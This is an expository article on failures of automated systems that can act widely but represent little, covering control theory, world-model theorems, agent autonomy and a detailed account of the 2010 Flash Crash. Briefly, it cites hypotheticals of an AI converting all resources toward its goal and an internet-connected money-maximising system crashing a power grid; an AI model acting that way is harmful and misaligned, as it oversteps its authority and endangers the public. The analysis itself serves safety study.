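# Failures of automated systems with broad authority to act and narrow models of the world

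## What does it mean to act widely and know little?

Automated systems differ in how much they represent about the world and in how much they can do to it, and the two need not match. A machine-translation system learns from millions of sentences on a wide range of subjects, but it can only return text. An order router, the program that sends a brokerage's orders to the exchanges, works from a few data fields, such as a ticker symbol, a quantity and a price. It has no information about who wants the shares or how much money it would be sensible to spend. Yet it can commit billions of dollars within an hour, as the router at the American broker Knight Capital did one morning in 2012.

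Systems like the router do much of the work in trading, industrial control, content moderation and benefit administration, and some of their failures have been expensive or cruel. Such a system can fail even when its goal is roughly right and its code runs as designed, because it lacks the facts that would have shown its action to be a bad one. People often blame these failures on a wrong goal or faulty code instead, and they disagree about whether missing facts are an explanation separate from the other two. They also disagree about whether the owner should supply the missing facts or take away some of the system's power to act.

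### Authority

*Action authority* is what a system can do without a person approving each act. An email filter that deletes suspected spam has some action authority, while one that only marks the message for the reader has almost none. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that permission to act directly can change the speed, scope and reversibility of the consequences, and that it removes a chance to review the decision beforehand. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) makes the same distinction for security software, where a program that recommends a firewall change needs different authority from one that deploys it.

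"Authority" can also mean formal permission, which may differ from what a system is able to do. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates the actions an agent can technically produce from the role its instructions assign and from the actions its governing rules allow. In one of its examples, a research agent could build a valid request to a broker although its rules prohibit placing orders. The practical sense of authority is the useful one for explaining accidents. If nothing blocks the request, the agent can trade, so the prohibition does not reduce its action authority.

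Four measures describe how much authority a system has. Range is the variety of actions it can take. A thermostat can switch a boiler on and off, while an office assistant program with a company login may be able to send mail, move money and delete files. Scale is how many people, machines or dollars those actions affect. Speed is how much the system completes before a person could notice and step in. Reversibility is how far anyone can undo the effects. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to AI agents, classes a financial trade, a deleted database and an email sent outside the organisation as irreversible, and a drafted email or a flagged database entry as reversible.

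Whether a system's actions can be reversed in practice depends partly on how fast it acts. A moderator can restore one wrongly deleted post in a minute, so the deletion looks reversible. But if a filter deletes forty thousand posts an hour, most of the posts it wrongly deletes will stay deleted.

A single overall score would hide much of the variation in what an agent is permitted to do. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that developers document permissions separately for each class of action, from read-only inspection through reversible edits to payments and changes that are hard to undo, because the same agent can perform both trivial and consequential actions. It also recommends that permissions specify the people affected as well as the resource, since access to a shared calendar does not imply authority to cancel someone else's meeting.

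An agent's power to act is also distinct from the breadth of its competence. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes AI agents along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) summarises efficacy as the ability to interact directly with the environment, and generality as the ability to work across different roles and tasks. An agent can score high on all four dimensions and still have no information about the customer whose account it is closing.

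### Knowledge, and three ways to block the wrong card

A *world model* is what a system represents, explicitly or implicitly, about the state of the things it acts on and how they respond. A chess program's world model is the position on the board and the rules for changing it. When a program's model is explicit, it is fairly easy to tell what the model leaves out. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, defined a program's ontology as the set of entities its variables range over, which is essentially what the program can have information about. If no variable stands for a thing, the program cannot take it into account. Systems that learn from data provide no such list, so researchers have to infer what they represent from their behaviour or from the numbers inside them.

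The remaining terms are easiest to see in one example, a bank's automatic fraud filter that blocks payment cards.

- *Context* is the set of facts that determine whether an action is a good one in the case at hand. For the filter, one such fact is whether the cardholder is travelling.
- *Context ignorance* is the condition of acting without a representation of those facts. A payment arrives from Lisbon, the filter has no record of the customer's holiday, and it blocks her card.
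- *Misspecification* is a difference between the objective or rule that a system has and what its owners or users want. The bank tunes the filter to stop as many fraudulent payments as possible, forgets to count the honest ones it stops along the way, and the filter blocks her card.
- A *bug* is a fault that makes a system behave differently from its own design. The program misreads a decimal comma, takes a ten-euro lunch for a thousand-euro one, and blocks her card.

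The customer at the restaurant cannot tell these apart, but in clear cases the bank can, by asking whether the filter needs travel data, a different target or a corrected line of code. Real cases are seldom so clear. Tomašev and colleagues define reward misspecification, the machine-learning version of the problem, as designers giving a system an imperfect or incomplete objective. An objective can be incomplete because nobody represented the fact it should have included, so context ignorance may just be misspecification under another name.

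A world model is *narrow* when it omits facts that the quality of the system's actions depends on. Whether a model is narrow therefore depends on what the system's actions affect, not only on how many facts the model contains. A thermostat represents only a temperature and a setting. It has no variable for the people in the house or the price of fuel, but in an ordinary house its model is not narrow, because switching the heating a few minutes early or late does no harm that those facts would have prevented.

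Now suppose an electricity company links a million electric heaters and switches them all at once. Each thermostat represents exactly what it did before. But the combined load can now disturb the grid, so the state of the grid has become a fact on which the quality of the action depends, and the old model omits it. Nobody removed any knowledge; the scale of the authority grew and the model stayed where it was. (Control theorists have proved results, under stated assumptions, about how much a controller must represent.)

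### Four combinations

Crossing authority with knowledge gives four cases. "Broad" and "narrow" here describe what a system represents compared with what bears on its job.

| | Narrow knowledge | Broad knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Limited authority | MYCIN, an early program that advised physicians on infections | Machine translation |
| Wide authority | Order router | Language-model agent with access to tools and accounts |

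MYCIN shows that a program with a narrow model of the world can perform well when it can only give advice. A physician answered the program's questions about the patient, the suspected organisms and the laboratory results, and it then recommended a course of antibiotics. McCarthy reports that, within its intended use, it scored better than practising physicians and as well as experts in bacterial diseases. Its ontology included bacteria, symptoms, tests and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death.

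When someone entered cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy remarks that this would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely be dead of cholera long before then. A physician would know to treat the diarrhoea as well. McCarthy therefore concluded that the program could manage without common sense as long as the physician using it had some and knew what the program could not do. If the program were connected to an infusion pump, with no physician in between, the same omission could kill the patient.

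MYCIN's limited authority protected patients only if whoever read its advice was competent, though, and this was disputed at the time. McCarthy found that some experts thought the program was nowhere near usable outside experiments because it did not recognise its own limits, but he suspected that programmers underrate their users. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a reviewer needs adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse for this arrangement to work. If the reviewer approves by habit, the system has more authority than its design suggests.

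The fourth combination is the newest. A *language-model agent* is a language model that uses software tools over several steps to do things such as edit files, run programs and send messages. These agents' authority varies a lot in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent built on the company's models). A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

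Those figures suggest that agents' authority was mostly modest at the start of 2026, but broad in a minority of cases. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, new users let the agent run without manual approval about 20% of the time, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so over 40% of the time. The tool-call figures are uncertain because one of Anthropic's models classified the calls and the company could not see what review its customers carried out downstream. Even if only a small share of actions are irreversible, their number can be large because agents take so many actions.

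A system in this corner of the table may have broad general knowledge but know little about the situation in which it is acting. An earlier draft by McCarthy, *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983), describes common-sense thinking as a way of choosing an action using both general knowledge of the world and the facts of the situation. A language model picks up a great deal of general knowledge in training, but it has to get situational knowledge some other way, including who is affected, what the owner authorised and what the agent has already done. A model trained on every database manual in print may have no information on whether a particular database is the only copy. For the purpose of deleting that database, the agent belongs in the same corner of the table as the router.

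### Drexler on tasks and knowledge

K. Eric Drexler, writing at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, made the best-known argument that knowledge and authority can be separated. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services, rather than as the single agent with far-reaching goals that much of the literature had pictured. The transcript of an earlier talk, EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), describes AI systems as doing something that someone supposedly wants, in bounded time and with bounded resources. The 2019 report adds bounds on the scope of action and on permissible side effects.

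The bounds are there because an agent with an open-ended goal has reason to acquire resources and protect itself, whatever the goal is. Drexler recalls the computer scientist Marvin Minsky observing that even an agent trying to play the best possible chess could benefit from converting every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery. A system whose task is to translate one sentence gains nothing from doing this, because its task ends once the sentence is translated, however much intelligence goes into it.

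In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) proposed making systems safer by restricting what they know. This "knowledge metering" controls the information a system receives so that it becomes a powerful specialist in, say, theorem proving but knows nothing about language or politics. Its ignorance can serve as a safety feature because it only answers problems that people set. Drexler concedes, however, that it may be extraordinarily hard to judge what a system could infer from informal knowledge about the world, and that safe components could form a risky system when combined.

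Drexler argues in Section 21 of the 2019 report that restricting a system's knowledge is often unnecessary. Good translation draws on knowledge of human motives, cultural references, sport and technical subjects, so developers have good reason to supply more of it. Google's system of the time had trained on tens of millions of sentence pairs. A multilingual version handled twelve language pairs and encoded sentences with the same meaning similarly, whatever their language. Drexler takes this as a sign that the system represented meaning to a substantial degree independently of language. Its task was still to turn one string of text into another. More knowledge improves the translations without adding to the actions the system can take.

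This example refutes the claim that safe behaviour requires limited knowledge, because it is a real system with broad knowledge and a tightly bounded task. Drexler expects a wide range of other tasks to follow the same model but calls the extent of that range an open question. He also warns that applying similar understanding to unconstrained profit maximisation by autonomous corporations could create enormous risks. Elsewhere in the report, he imagines a system with read and write access to the internet and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It might crash a power grid to raise the value of a bet against a share. Knowledge makes that system more dangerous, because a program with no model of power grids or share prices could not find the scheme.

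The fact that a system can know a lot while doing little doesn't show whether it can do a lot while knowing little. Drexler comes closest to addressing this second case in section 17.5, where he argues that developers should build broad systems out of well-focused components. He notes that a model of an open environment such as a road may fail to represent children chasing balls, which is rare on roads but common on playgrounds. He proposes drawing on a component that has learned about people in other settings. He offers this as an illustration and reports no test of it. Still, the example is evidence against a simple reading of section 21, because driving a particular car on particular streets is a bounded task by his own criteria, yet it requires knowledge of much more than those streets.

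Bounded tasks also differ in what keeps them bounded. Translation stays bounded because the system outputs only text, though this also depends on the reader, since a person with power may act on a bad translation. An order router also has a bounded task, which is to fill an order and then stop. But it can stop at the right point only if it has a reliable record of how much it has already bought. Without that record, it keeps buying indefinitely, even though its instructions still set a limit. A fixed spending cap would work without the record, and Drexler's discussion of allocated resources allows for one. He does not work out how much a system must know before it is safe to give it a certain amount of authority, or when a cap can substitute for that knowledge.

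## How much must a controller know?

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had partly answered the question that Drexler left open, decades before Drexler's report. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he worked out how many situations a controller must tell apart to keep an outcome steady, and called his finding the *law of requisite variety*. A *controller* here is anything that acts on a process to keep some outcome where its owner wants it, such as a thermostat, an autopilot or a drug pump.

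### Counting disturbances

In Ashby's set-up, a disturbance occurs, the controller picks a response, and the two together determine the outcome. Ashby assumes that two different disturbances never lead to the same outcome if the response is the same. *Variety* is the number of different possibilities, so the variety of outcomes can't be less than the variety of disturbances divided by the variety of responses. To guarantee a single outcome, a controller needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

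Suppose a dial has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7 in a circle. A disturbance moves it forward from 0 by 0 to 7 positions, each equally likely, and a controller has to turn it back. Each of the eight disturbances needs a different response. If the controller can only distinguish small disturbances (0 to 3) from large ones (4 to 7), it has one response for each class. Each response is right for at most one disturbance, so the controller is right in at most two cases of eight. Choosing responses at random within a class doesn't raise the average above two in eight.

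| Knock forward | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Error left over | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The law also has a version for probabilities. It uses Shannon entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable something is. Eight equally likely disturbances have 3 bits of entropy, and two equally likely responses have 1 bit. Anyone who knows the response and the outcome can work out which disturbance occurred, because under a fixed response no two disturbances share an outcome. The response and the outcome must therefore carry at least as much information between them as the disturbance does:

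H(disturbance) ≤ H(response) + H(outcome)

With 3 bits of disturbance and 1 bit of response, at least 2 bits of uncontrolled variation remain in the outcome. The dial leaves exactly 2 bits because its four possible errors are equally likely.

The entropy version depends more on Ashby's assumption than the simple count does. Suppose the dial belongs to a combination lock, which opens at the right position and stays shut at all others. The controller is still right in only two cases of eight, but the outcome has just 0.81 bits of entropy, well below the supposed minimum, because all the wrong positions give the same result. The outcome can therefore be predictable even when the controller usually fails.

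The law doesn't require a controller to distinguish disturbances that need the same response, so a thermostat can treat different causes of cold alike. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise argues that learned models need to capture only the properties that matter for their purpose.

A controller can fall short because it has too few responses or because it can't tell apart situations that need different responses, and adding responses doesn't fix the second problem. The dial controller has eight settings but can make good use of only two. Similarly, if a bank's fraud filter has no travel records, also letting it freeze whole accounts makes its mistakes more damaging without helping it recognise honest travellers.

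### The good regulator theorem

Requisite variety concerns how many situations a controller distinguishes, but it doesn't settle whether the controller must contain some kind of model of the process. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that it must. They thought this would require designers of controllers to build models, which had been optional, and would give the study of the brain a theoretical basis.

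Their proof starts with a system that can be in various states, each with a fixed probability. The regulator picks a response to each state, possibly at random, and the state and the response together fix the outcome. A regulator is successful, by their definition, if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome.

Suppose that in one state a successful regulator sometimes picks a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B, and that overall A occurs 60% of the time and B 40%. If the regulator shifted some of its choices in that state from B to A, so that the overall split became 70 to 30, the entropy of the outcomes would fall from 0.97 to 0.88 bits. But a successful regulator already keeps this entropy as low as possible, so this is a contradiction. All the responses that a successful regulator uses in any one state must therefore lead to the same outcome.

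The regulator can therefore use the same one of those responses every time without performing any worse. If it does this for every state of the system, its response is a function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator the simplest optimal one, and a model of the system, because each state corresponds to a definite response.

This result is much weaker than the title suggests. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, and describe those as unnecessarily complex. A function can also be uninformative. If the same response is best in every state, a regulator that always gives that response qualifies as a model of the system. Since success means low entropy, a heater that reliably holds every bedroom at 60°C would count as a good regulator.

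The mathematical physicist John Baez reported in a 2016 blog post that he got stuck on the paper because it used basic notation in unusual ways and did not clearly state its hypotheses or conclusion. He offered his own guess at the theorem's core. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth called the title and summary perhaps the most misleading he had seen on a mathematics paper. He argued that the claim is false if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables from some information about them. The proof shows only that the regulator behaves like one that reconstructs the state and then acts on it.

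Wentworth also pointed out that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state at the start. It therefore can't show that a regulator has to work the state out from partial evidence, which is the interesting problem for most real controllers. (A later post, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, proves a version for a regulator with imperfect knowledge.)

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, tried to preserve the intuition by changing what counts as having a model, because many simulated creatures and simple robots do their tasks with no apparent model. In their set-up, an agent and its environment each have states that change step by step, and an observer marks some combinations of states as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is some group of good combinations that the pair never leaves once inside.

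Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, which update consistently as it acts and receives sensor readings. For example, if a room is always between 19 and 22 degrees when its thermostat has the heating on, the observer can treat "heating on" as the belief that the temperature is in that range. The theorem also covers regulators that observe only part of their environment.

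The result of Virgo and colleagues also applies to a doorstop, which has one internal state that never changes. An observer can interpret that state as a permanent belief that everything is in order. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial. Their example at the other extreme is a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model. Their result also means that an owner who knows a system has a model still knows very little about whether it is safe to deploy. It is more useful to ask which facts in the world would change the system's internal state.

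### Feedback without a model of the cause

An ordinary thermostat measures the temperature of the room and switches the heating on when the reading is too low. This is *feedback*, and because the thermostat measures the outcome it controls, it can cope with disturbances that it doesn't represent, such as a change in the weather, an open window or extra guests.

Feedback doesn't break the law of requisite variety, because the thermostat can act repeatedly. One on-or-off decision a minute supplies at most 1 bit, but an hour of them supplies up to 60. Even the dial controller could identify its knock from three different yes-or-no readings if the dial stayed put in the meantime, the controller stored the readings, and no wrong position did lasting harm. A system that acts fast and irreversibly may do lasting damage before it gets a second reading.

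Conant and Ashby considered feedback a primitive method because an error has to occur before the regulator can correct it, so some variation in the outcome always remains. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain raises heat production when the blood cools. In a stream of icy air, however, nerves in the skin register the cold before the blood cools, and the blood temperature rises without falling first. Responding to the cause of an error before the error occurs can in principle give perfect control, but the cow needs an extra sensor to do this and a response that suits what the sensor registers.

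Engineers can nevertheless make a feedback controller very accurate without giving it a model of what causes the error. A heater whose output is proportional to the error, the gap between the target and actual temperature, always leaves the room slightly cold, because at zero error it would supply no heat. Engineers fix this by also basing the output on a running total of past errors. The total grows until the error disappears, then holds the heating at the level that offsets the cold. If the cold keeps deepening at a steady rate, though, some error persists, because the heating must keep increasing and the total grows only while the room is too cold.

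Control theorists have generalised this observation as the internal model principle, often stated as the claim that a feedback regulator must incorporate a dynamic model of its environment. *The Internal Model Principle*, an online explanation of the theorem, says that every word of that claim needs qualification. Roughly, to correct a disturbance perfectly, a controller must reproduce the pattern that the disturbance follows over time. It needs no information about whether the cold comes from a window or a broken boiler.

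All of this depends on the sensor reading being correct. If a thermostat's sensor sticks at 15 degrees, below the target, the heating never stops, and the running total of the error makes the controller push harder the longer the false reading lasts. Something similar happened on the Boeing 737 MAX, where a faulty sensor led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly.

Delay can cause trouble even when every reading is accurate. Suppose a shower is ten degrees too cold and a controller corrects the full error it reads at each step. If its readings are current, it reaches the target in one step. If they are one step old, the water swings between ten degrees too hot and ten too cold and never settles. If they are two steps old, the calculated swings grow, to twenty degrees too hot and then forty too cold. An owner can fix the one-step case with either more knowledge or weaker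 action. The owner can give the controller a model of the delay, so that it allows for corrections already on their way, or have it correct only a quarter of each error, so that the water settles without overshooting.

Feedback offers no protection against harm that the controller doesn't measure. A gas heater with a blocked flue may use accurate, current readings to hold a bedroom at its set temperature of 20 degrees while carbon monoxide builds up. Better temperature control can't help the person asleep in the room, because the controller receives no information about the gas. Someone has to add a carbon monoxide sensor or limit what the heater may do without one.

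### Accidents as failures of control

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, used control theory to build a general account of accidents. She treats an accident as a failure to keep a process within safe limits, which can happen even if every part works as intended. Traditional methods instead trace an accident through a chain of broken parts and human mistakes. In her account, controllers include people and organisations as well as machines.

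Each controller has a world model of the process it controls, which Leveson calls a *process model*. In her account, control can become unsafe when a controller omits an action that safety requires, takes a harmful one, acts too early or too late, or stops too soon or carries on too long. One cause she names is a process model that doesn't match the process. Others include a faulty control algorithm, missing feedback and equipment that doesn't carry out the controller's commands.

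One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in December 1999. Investigators thought the legs had most probably produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, which the software registered as a touchdown, shutting off the descent engines while the craft was still well above the surface. On this account, the software had the wrong value for one crucial variable, whether the craft had landed. The software requirements had not described the false signals, so a program that met them could still destroy the spacecraft.

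Leveson, citing Ashby, also lists among the conditions for control that the controller must be or contain a model of the system. The 1970 proof establishes so little that this condition works better as engineering advice than as a law. It is good advice because it directs an investigator to a specific variable and to the route by which its value should have reached the controller. But it is open to hindsight, since after almost any accident someone can name a fact that would have prevented it and declare the process model incomplete. The diagnosis is more convincing if the investigator can also show that the controller could have received the fact in time and would have acted differently. Even then, people may disagree about whether the missing fact or a poor requirement was the cause.

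### Many goals require a wider model

The doorstop and the thermostat need so little information because each has only one job. Wentworth's repaired theorem covers a regulator that must be ready for many. The regulator receives some information and stores a summary of it. Before acting, it receives a second piece of information, which determines its task. A night nurse writing handover notes is in a similar position. One word would be enough if the day staff only needed to know whether the patient had eaten, but if they might have to make any decision about the patient, the notes must preserve everything the nurse has learned about the patient's condition.

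Wentworth sets four conditions. The regulator maximizes expected utility. It receives information in stages and must store a summary of the first information until it acts. The summary contains as little as possible, to save storage. The tasks are varied enough that any two different probability distributions over the system's states call for different behaviour in at least one task. Under these conditions, the summary must be equivalent to the full probability distribution given the first information. If two different distributions produced the same summary, the regulator would do badly at some task, and anything beyond the distribution would waste storage.

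Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reached a related conclusion by a different argument. They agree that the 1970 theorem amounts to showing that a regulator's policy is deterministic and then interpreting that policy as a model. Their own theorem concerns an agent that can pursue many different goals and chooses its actions without randomness. The environment has a finite number of states and rules that never change. The agent observes the state fully, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other.

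The agent must be competent as well. A goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals that the agent has to achieve in order. For every goal up to some depth greater than one, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can recover P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

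√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof works by giving the agent a choice. Suppose a machine starts with some fixed probability each time the agent presses a button. The agent opens with action A or action B, then presses the button 100 times. After A, it meets its goal if the machine starts at most k times, and after B, if the machine starts more than k times. A highly competent agent chooses the opening that is more likely to succeed. An experimenter repeats the choice with increasing values of k, and if the agent switches from B to A at around 35, the machine must start about 35% of the time. The experimenter can therefore recover the probability from the agent's choices, whether or not its designers gave it an explicit model.

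For an event with a probability of one half and a failure rate of 10%, the formula allows an error of up to about 0.24 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. Agents that manage longer plans must therefore contain more accurate models. Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered models improved with goal depth at about the predicted rate, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. This suggests that the competence condition is stricter than necessary.

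The bound is weak for rare events. If an event has a probability of 1%, the permitted error at depth 101 is about 1.5 percentage points, so even an agent that treats the event as impossible can satisfy the bound. Richens and colleagues note that such agents need not learn low-probability transitions. This is a serious gap for safety because many accidents begin with rare events.

They also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action does not need to contain such a model. Many automated systems with great power to act are closer to this kind of agent than to a general one. An order router can spend large sums but pursue only one kind of goal, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to contain a model of the market.

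*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and observe only part of their environment, provided their failure rate is below one half. The extension still defines goals by the true state of the environment, so an agent can achieve a goal without any sign that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concern only what the agent observes, even an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. For example, an alarm system whose only goal is a clear screen can achieve it perfectly with no information about whether the fire is out.

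## What did trading algorithms leave out in the 2010 Flash Crash?

On 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell a further 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. Staff at two federal regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the Flash Crash and published their conclusions in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) printed an edited summary. The staff traced the start of the fall to a program that set the pace of its selling by how many contracts had traded in the past minute. Later researchers have argued more about how much the program mattered than about what it did.

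### The sell order

The seller was Waddell & Reed, a mutual-fund company, although the staff report didn't name it. It was trading the E-mini, a futures contract that gains or loses $50 for each point the S&P 500 share index moves. The company owned shares and wanted protection in case their price fell, so it set out to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. No trader had changed its position in the E-mini by so much in one day that year.

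Waddell & Reed used an algorithm programmed to target sales of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". It started at 2:32 p.m. in New York and needed no approval for each sale. It could only sell, but it could sell a lot quickly, and the only way to undo a sale was to buy the contract back at the new market price.

The company had made a sale at least as large within the previous twelve months. That time it combined orders entered by hand with several algorithms that took account of price, time and volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May the whole order took about 20 minutes. The market was under unusual strain that day, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows that the company had used a slower method before.

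The European debt crisis had strained the market. By 2:30 p.m., the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade constantly but hold very little, probably bought the first contracts the algorithm sold. They built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them from 2:41 through 2:44, and the E-mini lost about 3% in those four minutes.

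With too few longer-term buyers, the high-frequency traders began buying contracts and reselling them to each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. Waiting buy orders fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The staff found that when trading resumed, prices stabilised and soon began to recover.

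The algorithm kept selling until about 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, so it must have sold the other 40,000 or so in the next six minutes, while prices were mostly rising. It therefore sold about 6,700 contracts a minute during the recovery, compared with 2,700 a minute while the market was falling. This means that the effect of its selling depended heavily on how many other people wanted to buy.

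### How the fall spread to shares

Arbitrageurs spread the selling from futures to shares. They profit from price gaps between similar assets. On 6 May they bought the falling E-mini while selling either SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, or the individual shares in that index. This gave the futures market extra buyers and put downward pressure on share prices.

Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell shares used programs that paused automatically when prices moved too far. Each firm then had to work out whether the prices were real, how much risk it was carrying and whether the exchanges would later cancel its trades. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Stopping was sensible for any one firm, but a significant number withdrew completely, leaving few buyers for the sell orders that investors kept sending.

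Some of those orders were to sell at the best available price, whatever it was. Once ordinary buyers had gone, that price could be a *stub quote*, a token offer that a dealer posts far from the market price only to meet a duty to keep quoting. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture went from $39.98 to one cent and back to $39.51 within about four minutes, according to an earlier study quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016). Other shares traded at $100,000.

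Over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. This reversed the most absurd results, but some firms told regulators' staff that uncertainty about which trades would stand had made them less willing to trade. Regulators also introduced circuit breakers for individual shares.

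### Why volume was misleading

Sellers of large orders care about *liquidity*, roughly how much they can sell without moving the price far. Volume is a convenient proxy for it, because a busy market usually has plenty of buyers. The staff report warned that high volume may not mean high liquidity when prices are volatile. The resale among high-frequency traders, for example, produced a great deal of volume but almost no lasting demand.

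The algorithm also created some of the volume that it measured. A simplified illustration shows how this could speed up its selling. Suppose that other traders' independent business comes to V contracts a minute, that the algorithm sold s contracts in the past minute, and that buyers resold each of those contracts k times within that minute. The past minute's volume is then V + (1 + k)s, and the algorithm's sales in the next minute are

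s′ = 0.09(V + (1 + k)s).

If V is 10,000, an algorithm that counted only independent trading would sell 900 contracts a minute. The table shows what happens when the algorithm counts all trading.

| Resales per contract (k) | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 981 | 988 | 989 | 989 |
| 4 | 900 | 1,305 | 1,487 | 1,606 | 1,636 |
| 12 | 900 | 1,953 | 3,185 | 6,313 | No limit |

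With four resales (k = 4), sales settle about 82% above the level without feedback. Each extra contract sold in one minute adds 0.09(1 + k) contracts to the next minute's sales. When k is above about 10.1, this amount exceeds 1 and sales grow without bound.

The algorithm still follows its instructions. If each contract it sells is resold four times, total volume settles at about 18,180 contracts a minute, and the 1,636 it sells each minute are 9% of that. Someone who checked the program only against its 9% target would find nothing wrong.

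We can't use the illustration to estimate how much of the real selling came from feedback, because it assumes that the number of resales and the amount of outside trading stay constant, and because the real order stopped at 75,000 contracts. The staff did find that the algorithm sold faster as volume rose, even though longer-term buyers and arbitrageurs had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales.

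The algorithm could have obtained only some of the facts it left out. It could have subtracted its own trades from the volume, but if each contract was resold four times, this would only have cut its excess selling from 82% to 56%. It could not have subtracted the resales too because, as *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) explains, the exchange did not publish who was trading. But the exchange did publish prices and the quantities waiting to be bought and sold at up to ten price steps from the last trade. The algorithm could have used these quantities to slow its selling when buy orders thinned out, without any information about high-frequency traders. A minimum selling price would have required only the published prices.

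Missing information convincingly explains this seller's behavior, because the relevant facts were available in time and a modest change to the rule would have taken them into account. It is less clear that the market would have been fine if the seller had used them.

### How much blame does the algorithm deserve?

The staff's own figures are fairly strong evidence against it. Between 2:32 and 2:45, traders who were reducing their positions for the day, rather than buying and reselling, sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while their counterparts on the buying side bought only about 50,000. The algorithm's 35,000 contracts exceeded the difference.

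However, subtracting those 35,000 contracts doesn't show what would have happened without them. Other people may have sold because prices were falling, and some buyers may have come in only because prices were low. Selling by this group was about 15 times its level in the same minutes of the previous three days. Subtracting the algorithm's sales still leaves about eight times that level. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit".

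Kirilenko and colleagues looked at whether high-frequency traders were to blame, using records of every E-mini trade over four days by more than 15,000 accounts. Among the accounts that bought and sold throughout the day without building up large positions, they classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. This group never held more than about 4,000 contracts during the four days, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Together, the two groups could absorb only a small fraction of a 75,000-contract order.

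Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the relationship between prices and high-frequency traders' holdings did not change significantly as the market fell, while the relationship for slower market makers did. The high-frequency traders kept buying and selling quickly while holding little, as they always had. This counts against the idea that they suddenly panicked, but their usual behaviour could still do harm. On the three days before the crash, they made about 34% of all sales to the best waiting buy orders, but 55% of the last hundred such sales before the best buying price dropped. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of others.

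This account leaves the large sell order as the trigger and explains why the usual intermediaries could not cushion its impact. It isn't fully independent support for the staff report, because the staff based part of their narrative on an early version of the same research. The statistical tests show how holdings and prices moved together, but not which caused which.

Aldrich and colleagues used the complete record of orders in the E-mini and SPY, including orders that never traded. They judged that the sell order, combined with the unsettled market, was enough to explain the crash. They also built a simulation with two high-frequency traders and one agent representing all other traders. The high-frequency traders sell when the price has fallen by at least two steps over two periods, and buy after a similar rise. The other agent trades at random. They defined a crash as a price range of more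 than 5% within about a minute.

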